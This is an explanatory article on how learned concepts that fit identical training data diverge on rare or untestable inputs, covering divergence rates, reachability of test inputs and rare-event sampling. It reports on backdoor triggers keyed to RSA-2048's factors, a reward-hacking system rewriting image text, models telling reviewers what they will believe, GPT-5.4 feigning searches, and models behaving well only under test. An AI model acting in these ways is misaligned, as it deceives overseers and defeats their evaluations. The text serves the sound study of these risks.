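# Telling Learned Concepts Apart When They Differ Only on Rare Inputs or on Inputs That Cannot Yet Be Tested

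## Two concepts that fit the same examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into categories. Developers collect examples, label each with the right answer, and run a training procedure that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. More than one rule will usually produce that match, so the classifier may learn the rule the developers had in mind or another that gives the same answers on every example they supplied but different answers elsewhere. Sometimes the right test picture can show within a minute which rule it learned. In other cases, developers cannot find out until the classifier is already in use, because the input that would expose the difference does not exist yet or because nobody knows its right answer.

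### A fable about tanks

The usual illustration is a story about the US Army. In the version that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published in 1992, researchers photograph a wood without tanks and the same wood with tanks half hidden among the trees, then train a neural network to tell the two sets apart. The network does well, even on photographs held out of training, but it fails completely on a new batch from the same wood. Eventually someone notices that the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, and that the network has learned to tell sunny weather from cloudy weather.

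The tank incident almost certainly never happened. The writer Gwern, who gathered decades of retellings for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, found no original report and contradictions on nearly every detail, including whose tanks they were and whether the giveaway was clouds, shadows or badly developed film. The story probably began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting at a talk in the early 1960s that a tank-finding network had only learned to tell bright from dim. Nobody seems to have confirmed his suggestion. The details still change in retellings. For example, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) credits the Dreyfus brothers with a network that told Soviet tanks from American ones.

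Taylor and colleagues relay a real case from the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days. A classifier learned to identify the bugs by the size of the bubbles in the slides. In medicine, *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on software for finding such shortcuts, lists models that used chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a drain) and a case in which the scanner's identity perfectly predicted hip-fracture labels. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* describes a risk very close to the one in the fable. If a study enrols one group of patients after the other, slow drift in a single machine's sensor can become correlated with the diagnosis.

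Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, call the underlying problem inductive ambiguity, meaning that the training examples fit more than one plausible concept. MIRI's talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) gives a simpler example. If a classifier is trained to recognise cats using only pictures of house cats and dogs, those pictures don't determine whether a wild cat counts as a cat. The talk also suggests testing for ambiguity by giving a new input to several models that have all done well on past data, and treating the input as ambiguous if their predictions differ.

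Choosing between two concepts that fit the same examples is a different problem from finding the exact boundary of one concept. A learner that used brightness to identify tanks could ask its user about a hundred half-lit photographs and learn exactly how bright a picture must be to count as a tank, but it would never discover that brightness was the wrong concept.

### Expression or text

The HappyFaces benchmark, from the company Aligned AI, is a cleaner example than the tanks, and anyone can reproduce it. It consists of photographs of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled set, every smiling face carries the word HAPPY and every unsmiling face carries SAD. A classifier could fit those labels perfectly using either the expression or the word. "Expression" and "text" are therefore *candidate concepts*, rules that all fit the labelled examples and any of which the model might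 have learned.

Given an unsmiling face with HAPPY written on it, an expression classifier outputs sad and a text classifier outputs happy. This image is a *divergence input*, an input on which the candidate concepts give different answers (Aligned AI calls it a "cross type" image). Neither answer contradicts the training labels. The correct answer is sad if the developers wanted an emotion detector, and happy if they wanted a program that extracts text from images.

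Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI explained the worry behind the toy example in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Suppose a system earns reward for images that count as happy and later gains the ability to change the writing on them. If the reward depends on the text, the system can earn it by writing HAPPY on images of miserable faces.

Counting exactly two candidates here is a human judgement. Armstrong's other example stacks two handwritten digits in one image, always zero over zero or one over one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of a zero would sort the images just as well, and so would hundreds of other fragments. Further data determines which of these are worth separating. If the system is then given many images with a zero over a one, the top and bottom digits no longer always match, but the curves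 within each digit still occur together.

### The divergence rate

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, give the situation a formal statement. A *source* distribution supplies inputs with labels. A *target* distribution supplies inputs without labels, and it stands for what the model will meet later. There is a set of concepts C₁, C₂ and so on, each a function from inputs to labels, and C₁ is the one the developers intend. On the source, every pair has a Pearson correlation of exactly 1:

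ρ(Cᵢ(x), Cⱼ(x)) = 1, for x from the source.

For yes-or-no labels this *complete correlation* means that the concepts return the same answer on everything the source supplies. On the target the correlation falls below 1, so somewhere in it the concepts must differ. With two concepts, the *divergence rate* is the probability that they do:

r = P(C₁(x) ≠ C₂(x)), for x from the target.

With more than two concepts, an input counts as a disagreement if any two of them differ on it. Daniels and colleagues, like Aligned AI, call the proportion of such inputs the mix rate.

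Take a batch of 1,000 unlabelled HappyFaces pictures of which 100 are mixed, split here for illustration into 60 and 40.

| Face | Word | "Expression" gives | "Text" gives | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | HAPPY | happy | happy | 450 |
| Unsmiling | SAD | sad | sad | 450 |
| Unsmiling | HAPPY | sad | happy | 60 |
| Smiling | SAD | happy | sad | 40 |

The divergence rate r is (60 + 40) / 1,000, or 10%. If the developers wanted expression, a flawless text reader still gets 900 of these pictures right, an accuracy of 1 − r, or 90%. It is wrong on all 100 pictures where the two concepts give different labels.

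The rate is defined for a particular pair of concepts and a stated source of inputs. The same two concepts have a rate of 0 on the labelled set, 10% on this batch, and 50% on Aligned AI's validation set, which holds the four combinations in equal numbers. On that validation set, one perfect text reader submitted as both of the classifiers the benchmark asks for would score 100% on text and 50% on expression. The average is 75%, and Aligned AI treats only scores above that level as meaningful.

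### Why a high test score does not settle it

Developers normally test a model on held-out data, which are examples from the same collection as the training set that the model has not seen. This can reveal that a model has memorised its training examples, but it cannot separate completely correlated concepts, because they give identical answers on such data and so earn identical scores. A bigger test set does not help, since expression and text would still earn the same score after adding ten million more smiling faces marked HAPPY.

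The two concepts are easier to tell apart when the correlation between them is strong but not perfect. In Waterbirds, another image benchmark, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. The exceptions have labels that contradict the background rule, and training methods can give them extra weight. The labelled HappyFaces pictures contain no such exceptions.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used strings of brackets to test how often real training runs split in this way. One rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The other also requires that the brackets nest properly. In training, every string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "(()". The team trained 270 small transformers (the network design behind modern language models), varying depth, width, regularisation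 and random seeds. All reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings.

The team then tried 1,000 strings such as "())(", which have equal counts but do not nest. Under the nesting rule, 66 of the 270 models scored 0% because they had learned to count, while another 28 scored 90% or more. The rest fell in between, and in some cases changing only the initial weights or the order of the training data moved the score by more than 90 percentage points. These are tiny networks on an artificial task, so the proportions should not carry over to large models. But a single pair of models that score differently is enough to show that the same training examples can lead to different rules, and this experiment produced many such pairs.

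On the divergence inputs, one group of 18 models followed neither rule and instead accepted a string if its first bracket was an opening one. That shortcut gets half of the negative training examples wrong, so these models must have relied on something else for ordinary strings. Whatever they had learned fitted the labels but was neither of the two candidate rules. Ruling out one candidate is therefore weak evidence for the other unless there is some reason to think the list of candidates is complete.

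D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in working systems. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many models with equally good held-out scores. In one study, they built 1,000 versions of a genetic score that predicts eye pressure. The versions differed only in which of several nearly interchangeable gene variants they used. They performed almost identically on British test subjects, but their performance varied widely on non-British ones, and a version's rank in one population barely predicted its rank in the other (a correlation of 0.135).

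The simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, infections early in an outbreak grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.3 with ten infectious days and β = 0.7 with two, and fitting the early counts more closely would not show which pair is correct. Yet the model predicts that about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and less than 5% with the second.

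D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from a more familiar failure, in which the unwanted feature improves the score. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, so a model that used the ink gained information that the skin alone did not show. In that case, the intended concept scores lower on held-out data. When the intended and unwanted features are completely correlated, both concepts score equally well, and accidents of training determine which one the developers get.

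### Ambiguity is not novelty

Out-of-distribution detectors, which try to flag inputs unlike the training data, are not a reliable way to find divergence inputs. An unsmiling face marked HAPPY divides the candidates, even though the training set is full of unsmiling faces and the word HAPPY, and only the pairing is new. A crayon drawing of a grin with HAPPY in green letters looks like nothing in the training set, yet both candidates answer happy, so a label for it would eliminate neither.

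The detectors have trouble even recognizing novel inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied the common kind, which judges an input by a trained classifier's confidence or internal features. They point out that a cat-or-dog classifier may label an airplane with full confidence if the airplane shares whatever feature separated cats from dogs. In their tests on 14 image models, confidence-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Photographs that showed several objects produced high uncertainty, even though they came from the same collection as the training data.

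That uncertainty is about which label fits a picture, which is different from two concepts disagreeing over it. A network that has learned to read the text will confidently label a picture happy when the word HAPPY is written over a scowling face. The disagreement appears only when someone compares the first concept with a second candidate, which is why some algorithms deliberately train several classifiers to differ.

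Taylor and colleagues regard inductive ambiguity and robustness to unfamiliar data as the same technical challenge under slightly different framings. Aligned AI keeps them apart, and its reason seems the better one. Labeling a divergence input tells the developers which concept they should be using, while labeling an unfamiliar picture only gives them one more label. In the batch of 1,000, one reliable answer about any of the 100 mixed pictures is enough to choose between expression and text for all 100, while answers about the other 900 don't help with that choice. Daniels and colleagues caution that a novelty detector used to find divergence inputs would have to avoid flagging inputs from new settings on which the concepts still agree.

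For HappyFaces, an input that separates the two concepts is easy to make. Someone can write HAPPY across a photograph of a scowl and ask the developers which concept they meant. A forecaster in the third week of an epidemic can't do this, because the observation that would separate the two curves is months away. So before a model goes into use, it should be established for any pair of candidate concepts whether anyone can obtain an input on which they differ, and whether anyone can check the right answer for that input.

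## Deciding whether a difference can be tested

Once a developer can describe an input on which two candidate concepts differ, two questions determine whether a test can separate them:

1. Can anyone produce the input now?
2. Can anyone check the right answer to it now?

"Now" means before deployment, with the money, staff and tools the testers have. If the answer to both questions is yes, the divergence input is *reachable*, however rarely it occurs. An *unproducible input* is one that nobody can create or obtain in time. An input has an *uncheckable answer* if no available person, tool or experiment can determine in time whether the answer is right. Either problem makes the input *unreachable*.

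| | Someone can check the right answer | Nobody can check the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can produce the input** | Reachable: an unsmiling face with HAPPY written on it | Unreachable: a request for a plan too complicated for any person to evaluate |
| **Nobody can produce the input** | Unreachable: a prompt containing the factors of RSA-2048, a particular 617-digit number | Unreachable: a blueprint based on undiscovered physics, submitted for a safety verdict |

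Spending on better judges may make it possible to check answers that can't be checked now, but it won't help if we can't produce the input.

### Five inputs sorted

The mixed HappyFaces picture is reachable, since it is easy to make and the developers know which concept they wanted.

A prompt that turns up once in a million requests can still be easy to test. Suppose a scheduling program has learned either the real calendar or the simpler rule that every fourth year is a leap year. The two agree on every date from 1901 to 2099, so training data from those years fits both. They disagree about 2100, which is not a leap year. Very few users will ask about February 2100, but a tester can ask today and look up the correct answer.

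A ten-year forecast is harder to test. Anyone can ask a model today what Japan's population will be at the end of 2036, but nobody can check the answer for a decade. If the model will instead make the forecast in 2036, using that year's news, developers can't produce the input today because it includes events that haven't happened yet. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this obstacle as one of the limits on developers' access to data.

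A plan that humans can't judge also has an answer that can't be checked, and there is no set date when it can be. Suppose a model is asked to completely redesign a national power grid. One candidate concept is "propose plans that work" and another is "propose plans that the reviewers will believe in". These differ wherever the reviewers are wrong about a plan, so the reviewers can't tell which concept the model learned. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the term "instrumental policy" for the habit of giving whatever answer will score well. Carrying out the plan would provide evidence, but by then the model is in use.

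Christiano also devised the RSA-2048 example, in which only producing the input is a problem. RSA-2048 is the product of two large prime numbers, and the company RSA Security once offered $200,000 to anyone who could find them. In the example, a model behaves well unless its prompt contains those two primes. A tester could understand this rule and still be unable to write the prompt that triggers the bad behaviour. Recognising the prompt would be easy, because the tester could multiply the two numbers and compare the result with the published 617-digit number. Judging the model's response would also be easy, provided that people can see the bad behaviour, because the developers want good behaviour whatever numbers the prompt contains.

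The example still holds as of 6 December 2026, because nobody has published the factors of RSA-2048. The largest number on RSA Security's list whose factors are known is RSA-896, which has 270 digits. Weis found its two factors in September with the help of the AI model Claude and published them in *RSA-896* (2026). The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 with the best public method. Weis's computation took roughly 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year), so the same approach would need about a trillion GPU-years for RSA-2048.

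A mathematical shortcut would change that, and there have been rumours of one. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed on 5 December that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected guesses about what was affected. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that RSA was, while other specialists suspected elliptic-curve cryptography. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the US government had revealed whether the findings break any standard or only weaken the assumptions behind it. At the end of November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing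 a separate claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048. Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, found no public evidence for it.

Anyone who had the factors could prove it by publishing them, but they might prefer to keep them secret. One person can therefore easily produce an input that another cannot. For example, someone who multiplies two primes of their own choosing knows the factors of the result from the start. If they planted a trigger that required those factors in a model, they could set it off whenever they liked, while an outside auditor with the same model could not.

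### Testable on any question

No one can test a useful model on every question it will be given. Jessica Taylor, lead author of the MIRI paper on inductive ambiguity, points out that this isn't necessary, as long as the model could be tested on any of them. Her example is a program that predicts how a person would answer a question after thinking about it for a short time. The program may handle far more questions than anyone could put to the person. But if two candidate predictors give significantly different answers to some question, someone can ask the person and find out which predictor did better.

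Taylor makes "testable" more precise with a thought experiment. Developers have ten candidate components, one of which is good, and they know nothing about the other nine. The behaviour is testable if they can build something about as good as the good one, using some extra resources.

A simplified case shows why this can work. Assume the good predictor is always right and the person's answers are exact. The developers start with ten predictors and run the remaining ones on each new question. If the predictions all agree, they are correct, because the good predictor's is one of them. If they disagree, the developers ask the person and discard every predictor that was wrong. Each consultation removes at least one bad predictor, so the developers will never need more than nine consultations, even over a billion questions. Noisy answers would raise that number.

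The developers don't need to know in advance which questions will divide the candidates, as long as they can get an answer when such a question comes up. If they can't get answers to even one type of question, a bad predictor can match the good one on all the others and never be discarded. The developers then can't tell which predictor is right when the two disagree on a question of that type.

Taylor distinguishes three situations, according to how the behaviour that matters is related to the behaviour that people can test.

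**The behaviour that matters is itself easy to test.** The short-term predictor is one example. Another is a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, because anyone can check its solution by substituting it into the formula. Taylor adds that passing this check may not be enough if the rest of the system uses the solution for something else, since some valid solutions could cause problems in that other use.

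**The behaviour that matters is hard to test but analogous to something testable.** For example, developers might be able to check predictions only for people who have thought for less than two weeks, while the system will rely on predictions of what they would conclude after ten weeks. Similarly, people can check a program that estimates mathematically defined numbers on those they can compute, then use it on those they can't.

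**The behaviour that matters is not even analogous to anything testable.** Taylor imagines an AI system that builds a model of the world, finds the concept "paperclip" in it, and tries to make as many paperclips as possible. Developers can check whether the concept predicts what photographs of paperclips look like. But planning to manufacture paperclips with new technology is a very different task, and a concept that predicts the photographs well could still be wrong for manufacturing. Taylor sees the same gap between predicting what people do and learning what they value.

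In the two-question procedure, the ten-week prediction and the paperclip factory both count as unreachable. Taylor's scheme adds a judgement about what to expect when no test is available. In the ten-week case, developers can at least hope for *transfer*, where training on testable inputs leads to correct behaviour on untestable ones. She thinks this situation isn't hopeless but strongly prefers designs that don't depend on transfer. Christiano is also sceptical that a learning algorithm will generalise reliably to a domain where nobody can tell whether it has.

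The weak point in the scheme is the word "analogous", for which Taylor gives examples but no test. Ten weeks of thought may differ from two in more than length, because a person might change their mind in week six for a reason that never comes up in the first two weeks. Developers could train a predictor on answers given after a day and test it on answers given after two weeks. Failure would be a good reason not to trust it at ten weeks, while success would be encouraging but would leave the step from two weeks to ten untested.

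### Accessible information

Christiano draws the same boundary by asking which facts people can get out of a model. Suppose a model is very good at predicting what Alice will say next, perhaps partly because it represents what she is thinking. People can easily check its predictions about her words, but they can't directly check a report of her thoughts. He gives several pairs of this kind, such as what a financial statement shows and how much money its owner has, or what appears on a computer screen and whether someone has compromised the computer.

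He calls information accessible if people can get it by either of two mechanisms:

- **Checking.** A person can verify the information directly, with the help of other accessible information.
- **Transfer.** The simplest model that supplies some accessible information also supplies this information.

Formally, the accessible facts are the smallest set that is closed under both mechanisms. One can build it in stages, starting with everything a person can verify unaided. Each stage adds whatever the facts already in the set make it possible to verify, and whatever else the simplest models that supply those facts also supply. The process ends when a stage adds nothing new. Repetition matters because newly added facts can make others verifiable. For example, once technicians have checked that a thermometer is accurate, they can use it to check claims about temperature that they couldn't have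 judged by touch.

Christiano's example of transfer is a model trained to predict the next minute, hour or day. If the simplest way to do that is an accurate physical simulation, the same simulation might also work for a month or a year. He calls this transfer "dicey" and says he doesn't know whether long-term predictions are accessible. He is more pessimistic about Alice's thoughts. Even if the model represents them, it would need additional machinery to describe them in words, and it doesn't need that machinery to predict her speech.

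"Accessible" is therefore a broader term than "reachable". A correct ten-year forecast might be accessible by transfer, but the forecasting question is still unreachable, because nobody can check the answer before 2036. A reader who confuses the two terms could mistake a hope about generalisation for a test result.

Christiano recognises that some facts are harder to verify than others, but for his purposes it is enough that someone could test a fact even once during training. Randomised experiments also let him check counterfactual claims about what Alice would do, with some probability of error, but only under conditions that he can create.

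That remark helps with the RSA-2048 model. "This model would behave well if it saw the factors" is a counterfactual claim about a condition that no tester can create, so no tester can check it by experiment. Yet the right answer on that input is obvious, so anyone could judge the model's response once it gave one. If testers confuse judging a response with finding out in advance what it will be, every input they can't produce will also seem to have an answer they can't check, and they may spend money on expert judges when they need a way to produce the input.

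### "Not yet" and "never"

A judgment that an input is unreachable may stop being true. On 18 September 2026, a tester relying on public knowledge could not have exposed a model that misbehaved on seeing the factors of RSA-896. Two days later, the tester could have copied the factors from Weis's web page. Similarly, the inventors of RSA published a 129-digit number as a challenge in 1977, and its factors remained unknown until 1994, when more than 600 volunteers finished factoring it on about 1,600 machines.

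Whether a difference can be tested also depends on budget and tools. In September 2026 an engineer at the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number, using about $400,000 worth of computing and an existing factoring program that an AI agent had helped adapt for graphics processors. The factors of such a number are therefore an expensive input that a well-funded laboratory can produce but a graduate student still can't. Taylor's two-week limit is also a budget limit. Someone with enough money could pay people to think for ten weeks, unless the product had to ship in five.

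A difference that can be tested now can also become untestable later. A predictor of one person's answers can no longer be tested once that person dies. A team that can evaluate a model's plans this year may be unable to evaluate its plans next year if the model improves faster than the reviewers do.

Philosophers of science say that evidence underdetermines a theory when it isn't enough to settle whether to believe the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the idea with someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. We can rule out six oranges from the total, but we can't tell whether the person bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. This underdetermination is *transient* because further evidence, such as a look in the shopping bag, could settle the matter.

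Underdetermination is *permanent* if no possible evidence could decide between the competing hypotheses. The standard example comes from Newton's physics, in which a universe at rest in absolute space and the same universe drifting through it at a constant speed would always look identical to everyone inside.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that people should be slow to conclude that no observation could ever separate two theories. What counts as an observation depends on the science and instruments of the day. Scientists also need background assumptions to derive predictions from a theory, and these change too, so two theories that make the same predictions today may make different ones after a discovery in another field. Any such conclusion is therefore provisional. In 1835, for example, the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition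 of the stars, but within about thirty years astronomers were determining it from starlight.

This is a good argument against saying "never", but it is of limited help to a developer, who can't leave a question open for a century as a physicist can. An instrument that arrives in June can't be used to test a model before its release in March. For a test before release, "not yet" and "never" have the same effect, but they differ afterwards. The population forecast for 2036 can eventually be compared with the actual population, so someone can arrange to check it. No later event will show whether the model correctly estimated what inflation would have been last year if the central bank had left interest rates alone, although better economic theory might make one answer more credible.

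Sometimes nobody knows which of the two applies. For example, a model might misbehave only when it reads a text whose SHA-512 hash, a 512-bit fingerprint computed from the text, is all zeros. Cryptographers strongly suspect that such a text exists but have no proof, so a tester can't say whether the input will ever turn up.

Transient cases are also a concern because developers may not have thought of the rival concept. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argued in 2001 that the usual attempts to show that every theory has a permanently indistinguishable rival don't succeed. He was concerned instead with rivals that nobody has thought of yet and that the existing evidence supports just as well. Each such case is transient, but he thinks the history of science shows that scientists have repeatedly been in this position. Developers have the same difficulty with their list of candidate concepts.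 They can ask the two questions only about differences they have imagined, and some of the bracket models learned a rule that wasn't on the list.

### Where the sorting goes wrong

Rare inputs are easy to mistake for unreachable ones. If one in a million prompts divides the candidates, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 99% chance of containing none, but someone may still be able to write such a prompt in ten seconds, as with the leap-year question. After a failed search, an input should be called unreachable only if there is a reason why nobody could have built or found it.

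The opposite mistake is to treat a description of an input as the input itself. The phrase "the two prime factors of RSA-2048" describes exactly one pair of numbers, but typing it into a prompt would not trigger a model that responds to the digits of those numbers. A made-up pair would test only whether the model responds to made-up numbers.

Testers can also confuse getting an answer with checking one. People will usually give an opinion when asked to rate a plan. If ten of them like it, the developers have verified that ten people like the plan, but not that the plan is good. Christiano similarly contrasts whether an argument is convincing, which people can find out, with whether it is correct, which they may not be able to find out.

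Finally, the two questions apply to one input at a time, and one reachable divergence input is enough to separate a pair of concepts, even if others are unreachable. Christiano's RSA-2048 model is difficult because he designed it so that every divergence input contains the factors. For most pairs, nothing guarantees that every divergence input is unreachable. In the epidemic example, a hospital that tests its patients every day could find out within a few weeks whether they stay infectious for closer to ten days or two, without waiting months for the case counts.

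## Measuring a difference that shows up rarely

Suppose two candidate concepts differ on only one input in ten million, and all of those inputs can be tested. The simplest test is to draw inputs at random, run the model on them and look for wrong answers. This quickly becomes impractical, since it takes ten million draws on average to find one input on which the concepts differ.

### How many random inputs a test needs

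Let r be the divergence rate. One random input misses the difference with probability 1 − r, so n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If two concepts differ on a small fraction r of inputs and we test n inputs chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one input where they differ depends almost entirely on rn, the expected number of such inputs. That chance is about 63% when rn is 1 and reaches 95% when rn is about 3.

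Now let r be one in ten million, and suppose the model will answer a billion queries once it is in use. About 100 of them will expose the difference. A tester needs about 30 million random inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such case beforehand.

The same formula gives the meaning of a clean result. If n inputs produce no hits, the 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which so clean a run would happen only 5% of the time:

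(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, which gives r ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Random inputs, all clean | 95% upper bound on the rate | Failures this allows in a billion queries | Chance of a hit if the true rate is 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 | 9.5% |
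| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 | Over 99.99% |

Measuring the failure rate takes far more inputs than seeing one failure. A count of k failures has a relative standard error of roughly 1/√k, so estimating the rate to within about 20% (two standard errors) takes around 100 failures. If one input in ten million fails, that means testing a billion inputs, as many as in the deployment itself.

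If both candidate concepts are available as working programs, the tester can run them on the same inputs and count each disagreement as a hit. This measures the divergence rate without anyone knowing the right answers. Usually there is only one model and nobody knows which concept it learned, so the tester has to count wrong answers instead. In the HappyFaces batch, where 10% of the pictures were mixed, 30 random pictures would have a 96% chance of exposing a model that reads the text. At a divergence rate of one in ten million, 30 pictures with no wrong answers would be almost no evidence about which concept the model learned.

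### Replaying real conversations

The inputs have to come from somewhere, and a good guide to what people will ask a new model is what they asked the last one. OpenAI has tried this on its GPT-5 series under the name deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
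2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model grade the replies for each listed kind of misbehaviour, and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, after automatically removing information that could identify users. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of three earlier models. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and invented tool results.

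Across 60 comparisons, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product, and changes in what users asked mattered less. Without those differences, the worst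 error would have been about 2.5-fold.

The forecasts were better at predicting large changes than small ones. Among categories of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13. OpenAI's existing test, built from prompts that had caused problems before, did so in 7. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and no better on average under the scoring rule the team had fixed in advance.

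The team registered predictions before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the software after the release and registered the revised predictions reported here. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes by then, so the revised predictions were still blind, but they are weaker evidence than the same predictions would have been a month earlier.

Replayed conversations also don't look like tests. A model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests, which would make the measured rate too low. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluations, it labelled 5.12% of the replayed conversations and 5.38% of the real ones as evaluations, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for conventional tests.

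Replay is still random sampling, so the same arithmetic applies. OpenAI states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replayed messages contains one case on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. A difference that appears once in ten million messages is 50 times rarer than that.

Auditors need more cases to notice a kind of misbehaviour that isn't on the list. For the audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, Williams and colleagues assumed their search would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. Each kind must then have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, which requires an expected count of about 20. The threshold is therefore 20 in 700,000, or about 1 in 35,000,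 nearly seven times the rate the rule of three would give for that sample size.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure can be rare in two ways, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Let p(x) be the probability that the source produces input x, and s(x) the probability that the model answers x wrongly. The overall failure rate is

Σ p(x) × s(x), summed over all inputs.

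A failure rate of one in a million could mean that one prompt in a million always fails, or that every prompt fails once in a million attempts. Repeating the same prompt helps only in the second case. Two fixed concepts, such as expression and text, differ only on rare inputs, so showing the model the same smiling face marked HAPPY a million times is useless.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss if it checks only one answer per request. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

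A precise estimate for one input may be a poor guide to similar inputs. The team had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% under the most harmful of 25 rewordings. A tester who measured s(x) accurately for only the original wording would have badly underestimated the overall rate.

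### Making the rare event common

Importance sampling gets below the sampling floor by drawing failures more often than the source does, then correcting for it. Let h(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. Instead of drawing from the source p, the tester draws from another distribution q that favours failures. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x).

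The right-hand side is an average over draws from q. With k draws x₁, …, xₖ, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

A failure that q makes a million times more common counts for one millionth as much.

Suppose mixed pictures make up one in ten million of the source, and a tester builds a set in which they make up half, without changing how common each mixed picture is relative to the others. Each mixed picture has a weight of 0.0000001 / 0.5 = 0.0000002. If a text reader fails on 500 of 1,000 pictures from this set, its estimated failure rate on the source is 500 × 0.0000002 / 1,000, or one in ten million. This estimate uses a thousand pictures instead of a billion and has a random error of about 3%.

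The example is too easy, because the tester already knew which pictures would fail and how common they were. A real tester can calculate how likely the source is to produce any particular input but doesn't know which inputs fail. Most of the work is finding a q that produces those inputs. It must also cover all the failures that the source can produce. If q never produces one kind of failure, the estimate leaves that kind out, and the results won't show the omission.

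In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on rare events whose probabilities they could check. They used three small transformers (with one, two and four layers) and eight artificial input sources that draw each token (a word or part of a word) independently. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token as its next. They ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to find tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had to estimate those probabilities with roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs.

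Wu and Hilton tried two ways of choosing q:

- **Position by position.** This method calculates how strongly each possible input token pushes the model towards the target, then makes the helpful tokens more likely at each position separately.
- **Random walk.** This method changes one token at a time and favours whole inputs on which the target scores highly, so it can find combinations that work only together.

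Any targeted search for failing inputs can be used the same way, as long as the ratio p(x)/q(x) can be calculated for each input it finds.

### Extrapolating from ordinary activations

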